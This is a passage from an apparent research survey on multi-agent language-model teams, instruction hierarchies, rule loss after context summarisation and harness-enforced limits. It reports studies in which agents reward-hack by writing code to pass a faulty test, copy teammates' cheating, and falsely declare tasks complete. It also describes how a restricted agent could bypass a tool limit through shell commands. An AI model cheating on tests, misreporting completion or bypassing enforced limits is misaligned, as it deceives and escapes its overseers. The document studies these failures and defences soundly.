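- **Independent:** the agents work alone, and a final step joins their answers together without comparing them.
- **Peer:** the agents debate in rounds until they reach a consensus.
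- **Managed:** an orchestrator divides the task among workers that don't talk to one another, then checks and combines their results.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the workers, who can also exchange some messages directly.

With nine models and six benchmarks, this made 260 combinations. Tools, prompts and the total reasoning budget stayed the same, so each member of a team could take fewer steps than an agent working alone. The table gives the change in success relative to the single agent on five of the benchmarks.

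| Benchmark | Single agent's success | Independent | Peer | Managed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% | +74.5% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts on the web) | 31.8% | −35% | +9.2% | +0.2% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −5.4% | −3.1% |
| PlanCraft (crafting objects in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −41.5% | −50.3% |

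On the sixth, Terminal-Bench, which consists of command-line tasks, a manager reduced success by 19.2 per cent, while independent agents gained 1.7 per cent.

In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the kind of task affected success far more than whether the team had a manager. Average success was 47.7 per cent for peer teams, 46.3 for managed teams and 46.6 for single agents. Only the independent teams were clearly worse, at 37.0 per cent. In finance, where the gains were largest, the managed team succeeded 63.1 per cent of the time and the peer team 60.9.

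Financial questions are easy to divide among agents. One agent can read regulatory news while another searches company filings and a third estimates the effect on operations. But a single agent can craft a wall in PlanCraft in three steps: look up the recipe, place the materials and craft. A managed team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to different agents, although the lookup was instant and every agent already had access to the inventory. The extra messages used up the budget the agents needed for reasoning.

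Teams also tended to help less when the single agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. This was the most robust statistical pattern in the study, though the peer team's small gain on Workbench is an exception. Newer models will exceed that rate on more tasks, which would leave fewer tasks where a team helps. The results for individual models on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench are much less certain, because each is based on 20 tasks and could be off by about 20 percentage points.

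### Error in the work and error in the result

The study's best-known figures are for "error amplification" relative to a single agent, which Kim and colleagues put at 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for peer teams, 5.1 for hybrids and 4.4 for managed teams. The single agents already failed more than half of their tasks, so the first figure can't mean that independent teams failed 17 times as many.

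The figures are trace-level, meaning that they come from the record of the agents' steps. They estimate how much extra work arises when agents fail to coordinate, for example when one agent builds on another's mistake. Task-level error instead compares the shares of tasks that end in failure:

$$A_{\text{task}}=\frac{1-P_{\text{team}}}{1-P_{\text{single}}},$$

where $P$ is the success rate. For independent teams, the averages give $0.630/0.534\approx1.18$, or 18 per cent more failures. Kim and colleagues put the typical range at 1.1 to 1.3. Individual benchmarks vary more. Independent teams failed 1.92 times as often as a single agent on PlanCraft, whereas managed teams failed only 0.57 times as often in finance.

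A managed team can therefore waste effort on errors and still catch most of them before it finishes. Its orchestrator was particularly good at detecting when a worker had left out something established earlier. Such omissions affected 8.3 per cent of cases in managed teams, 11.2 per cent in peer teams and 24.1 per cent in independent ones. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, were most common in hybrid teams, at 12.4 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent in managed teams.

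The contrast between 17.2 and 4.4 is weak evidence for a manager as such. The independent team was an unusually poor version of a flat design because nothing compared its answers, so it had no way to detect errors. It is fairer to compare the managed team's 4.4 with the peer team's 7.8. Trace-level amplification also did not significantly predict success once Kim and colleagues controlled for their other measures.

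### How far the results can be predicted

Kim and colleagues tried to predict each combination's success from the model's general ability, the number of tools, the single agent's score and measures of coordination. They repeatedly fitted a formula to four fifths of the combinations and tested it on the rest. The cross-validated $R^2$ was 0.373, so the formula accounted for about 37 per cent of the variance in results it had not been fitted to. A typical prediction error is then

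$$\sqrt{1-0.373}\approx0.79$$

times what it would be if one always guessed the average. If guessing the average were typically wrong by 20 points, the formula would be wrong by about 16.

Measures of how the team coordinates account for very little of that improvement. A simpler formula that used only the model's ability and the numbers of tools and agents already reached 0.360. Adding the coordination measures raised the score by 0.013, far less than the variation of about 0.17 between rounds of testing.

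The formula was better at choosing an arrangement than at predicting its score. It picked the best of the five arrangements for 87 per cent of the combinations held back for testing, compared with 20 per cent for a random choice and 54 per cent for a rule based on the model's ability alone. But these combinations came from the same six benchmarks, and the result may partly reflect differences between benchmarks in the number of tools and the single-agent score. When the researchers held back a whole benchmark, the formula could not reliably predict success rates. A developer with a new kind of task would have to test the arrangements on it.

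### A manager that can send work back

The managers in Kim and colleagues' study divided the task, passed on information and checked results. In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026) tried to isolate a single power, the authority to reject work and order a revision.

The teams wrote business reports on 43 gaming laptops, using specifications and customer reviews from Amazon. A researcher, an analyst, a writer and a critic worked in turn, and a manager passed the work along. In the hierarchical version, the manager could send work back at most twice per report. In the flat version, it could only comment. Each version produced one report per laptop, with the same models in the same roles.

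A panel of five language models scored the reports from 1 to 5. The flat team's reports averaged 4.72 for usefulness and the hierarchical team's 4.62. The flat team also scored about 0.09 points higher on clarity, although that result depended on which judges were on the panel. The hierarchical team used 51.5 per cent more tokens and took 34 per cent longer.

The drafts help explain the difference. The hierarchical writer's first draft was statistically indistinguishable from the flat team's report. When the manager ordered a revision, the writer typically kept 88 per cent of the text and added qualifications. The finished hierarchical reports were no longer than the flat ones, but they had 5.0 hedging words such as "may" and "could" per thousand words, compared with 3.3 in the flat ones. In the 11 cases where the manager never sent anything back, the hierarchical reports scored slightly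 higher, though this could be due to chance.

A cautious sentence may be more accurate, so hedging isn't always a fault. The language-model judges may also dislike hedging more than people do. Two human raters compared 20 pairs of reports and chose the flat team's in 21 of 39 decisions, nearly an even split. The two versions also differed in more than the power to reject. The hierarchical manager read all the work so far, while the flat one read only the latest piece.

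Agachan and colleagues conclude that a manager's authority helps when the manager can verify the work and does harm when the manager can only offer an opinion. Their experiment supports only the claim about harm. A manager could check only the laptops' specifications, and 85 of the 86 reports had them all right, so there was almost nothing to correct.

They rely on other studies for the first half, citing OrgAgent, a layered system that beat flat teams on questions with short, checkable answers, and work by Muralidharan and colleagues in which flat teams did better at commonsense and social reasoning. They recommend that a failed check, rather than a manager's general dissatisfaction, should trigger a revision.

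### Cursor's web browser

In 2026 Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, tried a larger job than reports by five agents. It ran hundreds of agents at once to build a web browser from scratch. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* gives the company's account, and Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* gives a longer one.

Cursor first tried a single agent, which lost track of the project and kept announcing that it had finished. Cursor then gave a group of equal agents a shared file for claiming tasks. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, so that two agents couldn't change it at once. Agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and 20 of them got about as much done as two or three. Replacing the locks with a simpler method reduced the waiting, but the agents still chose small, safe changes and none took on the hard parts.

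The next design had a planner, an executor that led the work, workers, and a judge that decided whether to run another round. The agents coordinated better, but each round had to wait for the slowest worker, and the plan, made in advance, could not be adapted to problems found along the way. Cursor therefore gave the planner's role to the executor and dropped the judge. The executor now had to plan, assign, review and merge the work, and decide when to stop. It began to pause at random, do the workers' jobs itself and declare the project complete too early.

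In Cursor's final design, a main planner oversees the whole project and writes no code. It can hand part of the project to a subplanner, which can divide that part again. Each worker takes one task at a time, works in its own copy of the code, and doesn't communicate with other workers. When it finishes, it sends a report to the planner that requested the task, including any concerns and departures from the plan. Cursor also made agents summarise and rewrite their notes to keep the agents from drifting during long runs.

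Cursor originally added an integrator, an agent that checked the quality of all finished work and merged it. With hundreds of workers, the integrator became a bottleneck, so Cursor removed it and let the workers resolve conflicts themselves. The system later peaked at about 1,000 code changes per hour, which would have left a single integrator 3.6 seconds for each.

This hierarchy therefore controls its workers almost entirely by setting goals. It also tolerates errors. When Cursor required every change to be correct, one small mistake could halt the project while many agents tried to fix it at once. After Cursor relaxed this rule, the error rate stayed small and steady, according to Lin, though a release would still need a final round of repairs.

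The failures fit a classification by Cemri and colleagues in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). According to Kim and colleagues, it sorts 14 kinds of failure into three groups: poor specification, agents working at cross purposes, and poor verification. Cursor's vague instruction to implement web standards, which led agents to work on rarely used features, belongs in the first group, the struggle over locks in the second, and the false claims of completion in the third. Agachan and colleagues note that Cemri's team traced most breakdowns to the first two groups, which closer supervision would not necessarily fix.

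Cursor reported its own results and had no control group. The models and instructions changed along with the designs, and nobody ran the final models under the original flat arrangement. Cursor's report is good evidence that a recursive hierarchy can keep hundreds of agents productive for a week, but much weaker evidence that a flat team could not do the same.

### How an error spreads through a team

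If no one inspects every piece of work, an error may pass from agent to agent. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model this in much the same way as the spread of an infection. Let $s_i(t)$ be the probability that agent $i$ relies on a particular false claim in round $t$. In the next round,

$$s_i(t+1)=(1-\delta)s_i(t)+(1-s_i(t))\Big[1-\prod_{j}(1-\beta a_{ij}s_j(t))\Big].$$

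Here $a_{ij}$ is 1 if agent $i$ reads agent $j$'s output and 0 otherwise, $\beta$ is the chance that reading the claim leads an agent to adopt it, and $\delta$ is the chance that an agent drops it. The bracketed term is the chance that at least one of the agents that agent $i$ reads passes the claim on.

While few agents hold the claim, the equation is nearly linear, and the error grows if

$$\beta\rho(A)>\delta.$$

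$A$ is the matrix of links $a_{ij}$. Its spectral radius, $\rho(A)$, is the factor by which the links multiply a small error once the error has settled into a steady pattern.

In a star of ten agents, a manager exchanges messages with nine workers. If the manager's probability of holding the claim is 3 units and each worker's is 1, adding up what each agent reads gives 9 for the manager and 3 for each worker. Every value has tripled, so $\rho(A)=3$. In a mesh, each of the ten agents reads the other nine, so equal values of 1 all become 9 and $\rho(A)=9$.

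If $\beta=0.05$ and $\delta=0.3$, the error is multiplied each round by $0.7+0.05\times3=0.85$ in the star and by $0.7+0.05\times9=1.15$ in the mesh. After five rounds it has shrunk to 44 per cent of its original size in the star and doubled in the mesh. With the same agents, $\beta$ can be three times as high in the star as in the mesh before the error starts to grow.

The real teams were far from this threshold. Fitting the model to their records gave $\beta=0.67$ and $\delta=0$ for centralised teams, and $\beta=0.37$ and $\delta=0.025$ for meshes. For ten agents, $\beta\rho(A)$ would be 2.01 in the star and 3.33 in the mesh, far above $\delta$ in both. The agents rarely dropped a false claim after adopting it. In five of the six software frameworks tested, the claim eventually reached every agent, even in some teams with a reviewer.

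These results probably overstate how easily ordinary mistakes spread. The false claim was a plausible notice that a data source had moved, and the researchers put it in the starting agent's instructions, which agents have good reason to trust. The growth condition also misses chains where messages travel only one way. In such a chain $\rho(A)$ is zero, but an error at the start can still reach every later agent.

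In a star, an error spreads much further if it starts with the manager than with a worker, so a manager protects a team from its workers' mistakes but makes its own more dangerous. In a team built with the LangGraph framework, a false claim that began with the manager reached all the agents, while one that began with a worker reached only 9.7 per cent. In CrewAI, another framework, the figures were 100 and 15.9 per cent. Managers evidently adopted workers' errors less readily than workers adopted managers' errors, a difference that a single value of $\beta$ can't represent.

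### Cheating that spreads between neighbours

Agents can also copy one another's misconduct. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong. Agents could submit correct code that failed the test, report the fault, or cheat by writing code to pass that test, which their instructions forbade.

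When they worked alone, 7 per cent of agents cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three further rounds. The share was 44 per cent among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2 per cent among the rest. The planted cheats and controlled records in the smaller experiments are better evidence that seeing others cheat causes agents to cheat, because neighbours in the networks also share a problem, and agents may be more likely to cheat on some problems than on others.

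Rejecting cheats gave only limited protection. An AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents who then saw the cheats in the record cheated anyway. The reviewer only labelled the cheats, whereas an inhibiting wire in Brooks's design would have blocked them. Vaid proposes testing whether removing rejected work from the record would stop cheating from spreading.

Warnings from honest agents helped more if they came early. In the networks, they held cheating to 12 per cent instead of 30. After the system had accepted a cheat, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20 per cent when the same cheat had no label.

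The choice of model could matter more than any of this. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in 84 attempts where it could see an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test every time. The study shows that a test that accepts bad work can lead agents to cheat when they would otherwise have followed the rules. None of the teams had a manager, so it doesn't show whether one would have contained the cheating.

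### Teams that organise themselves

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) provides the most direct evidence against managers. In one arrangement, a coordinator gave each agent a role, and the agents then worked in parallel. In another, the agents worked in a fixed order, read all the earlier agents' output, and chose their own roles or sat out. With 16 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, teams that chose their own roles scored 0.875, which was 14 per cent higher than the 0.767 scored by teams with a coordinator. With two other models, the lead was about 12 per cent.

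In an earlier test with eight agents, however, those with complete freedom chose their roles simultaneously and scored 0.503, compared with 0.640 for those with a coordinator and 0.724 for those that took turns. Choosing simultaneously led several agents to pick the same role. In a separate test, a weaker model did better with fixed roles than with free choice.

The agents that took turns also had more information, because each could read finished work and the coordinator's agents could not. Some or all of their advantage may come from this rather than from the absence of a manager. The tasks were artificial, and a language model scored the answers.

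In *AutoScientists*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) used a better measure of success. Their nine agents improved machine-learning programs, so each idea led to an experiment with a numerical result. The agents proposed ideas on a shared forum, criticised them before running them, formed teams around promising directions and regrouped when progress stopped. On 24 biomedical tasks, they averaged 74.4 per cent on a ranking against human entries, compared with 66.1 per cent for a single-agent system. Both had the same computing budget for experiments, but the nine agents used more tokens.

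Gao and colleagues tested the effect of self-organisation by fixing the teams in advance while keeping the forum and shared results. Performance fell on all four tasks they tried. On one task, predicting whether a drug blocks a heart channel, a standard accuracy score fell from 0.867 to 0.807. This is the best evidence that agents benefit from being able to regroup, because little else changed. The experiment does not show whether a manager that could reassign agents would have done as well.

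*Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain when teams without a manager work well. Three different models learned ways of dividing up a discussion from a few practice problems. On five mathematics and physics benchmarks, the team averaged 66.7 per cent. Its strongest member scored 48.8 per cent alone, and 58.7 per cent when it played all the roles itself with about the same computing budget. Always picking the best of the members' separate answers would have scored 59.0 per cent, so the discussion produced correct answers that no member had found alone.

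On three benchmarks of knowledge and logic, the same approach scored 72.8 per cent, barely above the 72.1 per cent of one model playing all the roles. The team had produced a correct answer to 87.9 per cent of the questions but often failed to choose it. Pappu and colleagues measured how reliably outside models could tell the team's correct reasoning from its incorrect reasoning. Across the eight benchmarks, the team tended to gain more over its best member where outside models could do this more reliably, with a rank correlation of 0.90. These teams weren't entirely flat either, because one member designed the discussions beforehand and picked the final answers.

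### When review is worth having

A simple calculation connects several of these results. Suppose a worker is right with probability $p$. A reviewer sends back a fraction $c$ of wrong answers and a fraction $f$ of right ones. Revision corrects a wrong answer with probability $g$ and spoils a right one with probability $h$. Review then changes the success rate by

$$(1-p)\,c\,g-p\,f\,h.$$

Suppose $g=0.5$ and $h=0.2$. A reviewer with a good test might have $c=0.9$ and $f=0.05$. Review then adds 17.4 points if the worker is right 60 per cent of the time, and 3.6 points if the worker is right 90 per cent of the time. A reviewer that can't tell right from wrong and sends back half of everything would add 4 points in the first case and subtract 6.5 in the second. The last case resembles Agachan and colleagues' experiment, where the first drafts were already good and the manager offered mostly opinions.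 The example also fits Kim and colleagues' finding that teams help less when a single agent already does well.

Something other than a manager can provide the check. Gao and colleagues' agents could work without a manager partly because every experiment returned a score that they could all read. When the check is an automatic test, its quality matters more than who applies it, as Vaid's faulty tests show.

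A manager can also be useful for dividing the work. This helped Cursor's agents, whose project was too large for any one of them to keep track of, but harmed the agents in PlanCraft, whose task was a short sequence of steps. If a planner only divides the work, tests can do the checking, which avoids the queue that Cursor's integrator created. The planner's instructions also need checking, because in Xie and colleagues' star-shaped teams, an error that began with the manager reached every worker.

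## Ranked instructions and enforced limits in language-model agents

A manager agent's orders to a worker are text, and so are a company's instructions to the manager. Unlike Brooks's suppressing wires, text can't force its recipient to comply. A language model processes its rules, the user's request and the results from its tools as one stream of tokens, and it puts the rules first only if training has made it do so.

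### The instruction hierarchy

Each message to a model carries a role that shows its source. In 2024 Eric Wallace and colleagues proposed that models resolve conflicts between messages by ranking these roles, and called the ranking the instruction hierarchy. The first version put the system message, from the company that provides the model, above the user's message, which in turn ranked above the output of tools such as web search (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, *IH-Challenge*, 2026). OpenAI later added a developer role between system and user, for whoever builds an application on the model.

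Guo and colleagues define the ranking as a procedure. It starts at the top with $R_0$, which contains every response the model could give. If $S_i$ contains the responses that obey the instructions at rank $i$, each rank narrows the choice to the responses that also obey it:

$$R_i=R_{i-1}\cap S_i.$$

If following a rank's instructions would leave no possible response, the model skips that rank, so $R_i=R_{i-1}$. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) gives an example in which a developer tells the model to answer every message with a single haiku and a user asks for three romantic ones. No response satisfies both, so the model should write one haiku. Taken literally, the formula would also discard the romantic theme, because it treats the user's requests as one set. To keep the theme, the model has to apply the rule to each instruction separately.

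OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, adds a rank at each end of the hierarchy. Root rules rank highest, and no message can override them. Guidelines, such as a default tone, rank lowest, and the model may drop them if the context suggests it. Tool output and quoted text have no authority unless a higher instruction grants it. If instructions of equal rank conflict, the later one applies.

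OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision in October 2026 that reorganises the document around five values. The revision keeps the ranking of instructions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that a new section on human oversight tells models not to evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the new version "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one.

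OpenAI says that its production models do not yet fully meet the aim stated in the Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons, including that training cannot cover every situation and that a model may produce the right answers in training for reasons that don't carry over to new cases.

### Training a model to follow the ranking

Wallace and colleagues trained models to follow lower-ranking instructions that fit the higher ones and to ignore those that conflict. Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the same behavior. Each of their exercises contains a simple high-ranking rule, such as a required output format, and a short program that checks whether the response obeys it. A second model writes the conflicting lower-ranking messages, which get harder as the first model improves. Because the program checks only the high-ranking rule,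 nobody has to judge each response.

A model could score well on such exercises by refusing anything that looks like a conflict. Guo and colleagues therefore included harmless requests that only resemble forbidden ones, and counted refusing them as a failure.

Training GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, with this method raised its score from 0.83 to 0.95 when developer and user instructions conflicted, and from 0.84 to 0.95 when system and user instructions conflicted. Its score stayed at 0.86 for conflicts between system and developer instructions. The trained model did slightly worse in ordinary chat, where its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71 to 66 per cent.

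*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) creates training data by pairing two conflicting text-processing instructions and running a program for each, which yields one response to prefer and one to avoid.

### How often models follow it

Researchers can test whether a model follows the ranking by using harmless instructions, so that its caution about dangerous requests doesn't affect the result. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible rules, such as answering in English or in French. They put one rule in the system message and the other in the user's message, then swapped them, for a total of 1,200 tests.

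The six models followed a single rule 75 to 91 per cent of the time when nothing conflicted with it. When the system's rule conflicted with another, the models obeyed the system's rule in only 10 to 46 per cent of cases on average. A model that picked one of the two rules at random and always followed it would have obeyed the system's rule in 50 per cent of cases. The models also seldom mentioned the conflict, so a developer reading the output would often not have known that the model had broken a rule.

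Those models, which included GPT-4o, are now old. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, ran 499 conflicts between system and user on 32 newer configurations of models, five times each. The average score was 84.6 per cent, but it depended heavily on the model and on the kind of rule:

| Model | All system rules | Rules on topics and opinions | Rules on which tools to use |
|---|---|---|---|
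| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 97.9% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.6% | 98.6% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 97.7% | 81.6% |
| GLM 5 | 86.3% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 95.4% | 41.3% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 93.8% | 71.0% |

Agents act through tools, so rules about tools matter most for them, and the models broke these rules most often. The models obeyed a ban on one particular tool 89.5 per cent of the time but a ban on all tools only 53.2 per cent of the time. On a comparable subset, average compliance rose from 78.3 to 93.2 per cent when the system message stated the rule more firmly and told the model to ignore attempts to override it.

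A high score doesn't by itself show that the ranking caused the obedience, because a model may prefer one of the two instructions regardless of rank. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) controlled for such preferences by also putting both instructions in the user's message. They tested 41 conflicts on eight open-weight models, which followed the instruction in the system message in 10 to 96 per cent of cases. Moving an instruction to the system message raised obedience to it by 45 percentage points for Gemma 4 31B, but lowered it by 15 to 29 points for three older models.

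In one of those three, Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers used the model's internal activity before it wrote a word to predict which instruction it would follow, with 97 per cent accuracy. Predictions from the type of conflict and its wording were 80 per cent accurate. Altering the internal activity raised obedience on four conflicts from 13 to 53 per cent. That activity therefore contained information about the conflict even though the model usually followed the user.

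### More than a few ranks

An agent may receive instructions from a company, a project, several skills and other agents, and these need more ranks than the usual roles provide. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) labelled the instructions in 853 tasks with up to 12 numbered ranks. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 42.7 per cent of the tasks, GPT-5.4 39.4 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 33.2 per cent.

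These figures look worse than the earlier ones partly because a single mistake fails the whole task. A coding task had about six winning instructions, and a model that followed each one 87 per cent of the time, independently, would follow all six $0.87^6$, or 43 per cent, of the time. The ranks also made the tasks harder. When Zhang and colleagues kept the number of winning instructions fixed but went from six ranks with no conflicts to 12 ranks with up to 11 conflicts, accuracy fell by between 7 and 24 points, depending on the model.

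Another test changed the numbers on the ranks but kept their order, which should have made no difference. GPT-5.4's result switched between pass and fail on 16.4 per cent of the coding tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6's on 8 per cent, though some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs. More reasoning raised GPT-5.4's coding accuracy from 15.5 to 60.9 per cent, where it seemed to level off.

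Even a model with a very good score can fail during a long run. GPT-5.4 obeyed the system's rule in 98.3 per cent of conflicts in the simpler test. At that rate, an agent that meets 50 independent conflicts has a $0.983^{50}$, or about 42 per cent, chance of obeying the rule every time. Real failures cluster around particular rules, so a given agent could do much better or much worse.

### Rules that disappear in a summary

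In all these tests, the model could read the rule when it had to obey it. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long run the harness periodically replaces older messages with a short summary, which may leave out the rule.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured how summarising an agent's history affects whether it follows earlier rules. In one task, an agent learns early on that it must not email anyone outside the company. It then does unrelated work until the harness summarises the history. Somebody then asks it to send a document to an outside lawyer, and a program checks the address on the email to determine whether the agent broke the rule.

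Chen ran nine tasks of this kind three times on each of seven models. Agents with the full history broke no rules in 189 attempts. After the history was summarised once, they broke a rule in 30 per cent of attempts, with rates ranging from zero for GLM-5.1 to 59 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Agents that had never received the rule did what it forbade 47 per cent of the time.

Agents broke the rule because summaries had left it out. In 81 of the attempts that followed a summary, agents broke the rule in none of the 18 where the summary kept it and in 40 per cent of the 63 where it did not. Length alone didn't explain the failures, because GLM-5.1 always obeyed when given a long history that still contained the rule. It broke the rule 60 per cent of the time when Chen removed the rule from a summary, and never when Chen put it back.

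Rule-breaking depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7 per cent of attempts when using its own summaries and in 53 per cent when using DeepSeek's. An engineer who tests only the acting model could therefore miss the problem.

After a summary, violations of rules specific to one company rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 points for general safety rules, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models tend to follow these general rules from training alone. When Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88 to 23 per cent, and violations rose from 7 to 28 per cent. Repeated summaries also increased violations, which reached 78 per cent after four rounds.

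In this experiment, the effect of a summary depended on where the rule came from. When the rule was in the system message, which has the highest rank, and the harness kept that message intact, a summary caused no extra violations. When the rule came from a user's standing instruction, the agent's stored memory or a tool, violations rose by 50, 45 and 33 points respectively. Many of a company's rules reach an agent by routes other than the system message.

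To prevent this, Chen has the harness store such rules separately and add them back word for word after every summary. This reduced violations to zero in the main experiment and used about 47 tokens. Agents still completed 99 per cent of permitted actions. The harness guarantees that the rule is in the model's context, but the model can still fail to follow it.

### Levels with their own files

In *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents*, Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to everything an agent needs to remember. Their Salesforce design has seven levels arranged by time scale, from single tool calls lasting seconds to a goal lasting a week. Each level keeps a file of limited length that summarises the level below. Directives go down, while summaries and requests for decisions go up, much as in a layered robot controller.

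Worker agents and ordinary programs operate the lowest two levels, and a human is responsible for the top two. A more capable model, called the driver, operates the three in between. At each tick, the harness starts the driver, which reads its files, applies rules it wrote before the experiments began, decides what to do, acts, and updates its files. The driver reads at most 40 lines of any log and assigns longer reading to a worker.

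If the harness summarises or restarts the driver's context, the driver first reads its last saved state, then the human's earlier decisions, and then the plan, the open questions and the records of current experiments. The summary doesn't have to include the human's rules, because the driver reads them again from a file.

Nijkamp and colleagues gave the agent ten days to reproduce a published result in reinforcement learning, with a human checking in once a day. Over 211 ticks and 47 context resets, the agent ran about 40 experiments and referred 25 matters to the human, including nine decisions that only the human could make. It reproduced the result and, according to its designers, never lost track of the project.

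The levels also helped with the work itself. After three unsupervised worker sessions, one training job still took 958 seconds per step. The driver then listed six possible causes, each with a prediction, and sent one worker a new directive every half hour, based on the worker's latest measurements. The time per step fell to 180 seconds within one session.

Its designers call this single run of one agent an "existence proof". They didn't run the same model without the levels, and the supervised worker started with what the three earlier sessions had left. The run shows that a hierarchy of files can keep an agent working through dozens of resets, but not how often it would do so or whether all seven levels are necessary.

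### Limits that the harness enforces

One incident from the ten days shows the difference between a written rule and an enforced one. A worker that monitors a running job should not finish before the job does, because the computer may then sit idle until the next tick. After a worker first made this mistake, the agent's operating rules changed to require a warning in every worker's instructions. The mistake happened again, and the rule then became a guard in the harness that prevents a worker's session from ending while its job is still running. The mistake did not recur.

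Two mistakes are too few to estimate how well the written warning worked, but the guard has an advantage by design. A worker can overlook a warning, misread it or lose it in a summary, whereas the guard checks whether a job is running and ignores everything the worker writes. It acts like Brooks's inhibiting wire, and as in Simplex, simple software overrides a more capable controller.

*From Prompt–Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) makes such checks a general requirement. In this design, the model only proposes actions, and a gateway checks every action with effects outside the agent against the company's policies before any tool runs. Each tool accepts only inputs of a fixed form and runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no more access than the task needs. The harness also sets a step limit, and an agent that reaches it stops and hands the task to someone else.

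Several of the failures described above would be easy to prevent this way. In tests by McCauley and colleagues, models obeyed a ban on all tools only about half the time, but a harness can enforce the ban by refusing every tool call. Chen's program recognised a forbidden email by its address. If the same check had run before each email was sent, it would have blocked every violation the program counted, whether or not the summary had kept the rule.

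Enforcement works only for limits that software can check. A gateway can reject a refund above £100, but it can't easily check whether a customer deserves one. Rules about topics, tone or fairness mostly have to remain written instructions, and the models followed rules about topics well. A restriction must also cover every tool that could have the forbidden effect. If a company restricts the email tool but lets the agent run any command on a computer with network access, the agent may still be able to send email by running a command.

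Guards can also cause problems. The stop guard would keep a worker waiting forever if its job froze, so it needs a time limit, much as Brooks's suppressing wires did. A gateway blocks an action without supplying a better one, so the agent may propose the same action again or abandon a task it could have finished in a permitted way. The harness should therefore report why it refused the action.

### A language model in place of fixed priorities

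While these designs put ordinary software above a language model, *From Subsumption to Semantic Mediation* (2025) does the reverse by replacing the fixed priorities in Brooks's architecture with a language model. Four kinds of agent propose actions: one reacts by reflex, one uses a model of the world, one pursues a goal and one compares the value of different outcomes. The language model interprets their proposals and combines them into a single action, which it explains in words.

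Suppose a ball rolls into the road in front of a self-driving car. The reflex agent proposes braking hard, the goal-based agent proposes keeping to the route, and the world-model agent predicts that a child may follow the ball. Under fixed priorities, the reflex agent's proposal takes precedence and the car brakes. A language model could also use the prediction about the child to keep the car slow after the ball has gone.

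This addresses two old complaints about subsumption. Rosenblatt and Payton objected that an override discards information from the behaviour it overrides, but here the language model receives all of that information. The importance of each proposal can also change with the situation, which addresses Hartley and Pipitone's objection to fixing the ranks permanently.

Unlike the wiring, which always gave the same conflict the same winner, a language model may settle a conflict differently on another run or after a change in wording, as GPT-5.4 did when only the numbers on the ranks changed. It may also choose a compromise when none is safe, such as braking half as hard. The model also takes time to respond, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 14 metres in one second. Its explanation is more text from the same model and may not describe what determined the action.

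The only evidence for the design is a single driving scenario, reproduced in a Python program. This shows that the parts can work together, but not how often the language model chooses well. A more cautious version would let the language model combine the slower proposals but leave emergency braking to a fixed override that the model cannot block.

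## Whether layered control differs in kind from a collection of skills

Designers who leave emergency braking to an override that the language model cannot block assume that the override does something no extra skill could do. The strongest version of this idea is that layered control differs in kind from a collection of skills, however large. The argument has three premises: a governing layer keeps its authority whichever skill is active, each layer has its own memory and works at its own speed, and the lower layers still work if the top one fails. A skill library by itself has none of these features, because no skill outranks another, one model does all the work in one shared context, and nothing runs if that model stops.

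*Hierarchical Control for Robots in an Automated Factory* (Albus et al., 1983) describes a strict hierarchy, a tree in which every module has exactly one superior. The top module plans furthest ahead, and each level uses sensor data, reports from lower levels and predictions to break the goal it receives into subgoals for the level below. This design fits the first two premises well but not the third, because the lower modules get their goals from above. If the top module stops, they can only finish the subgoals they already have.

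### Authority through set points

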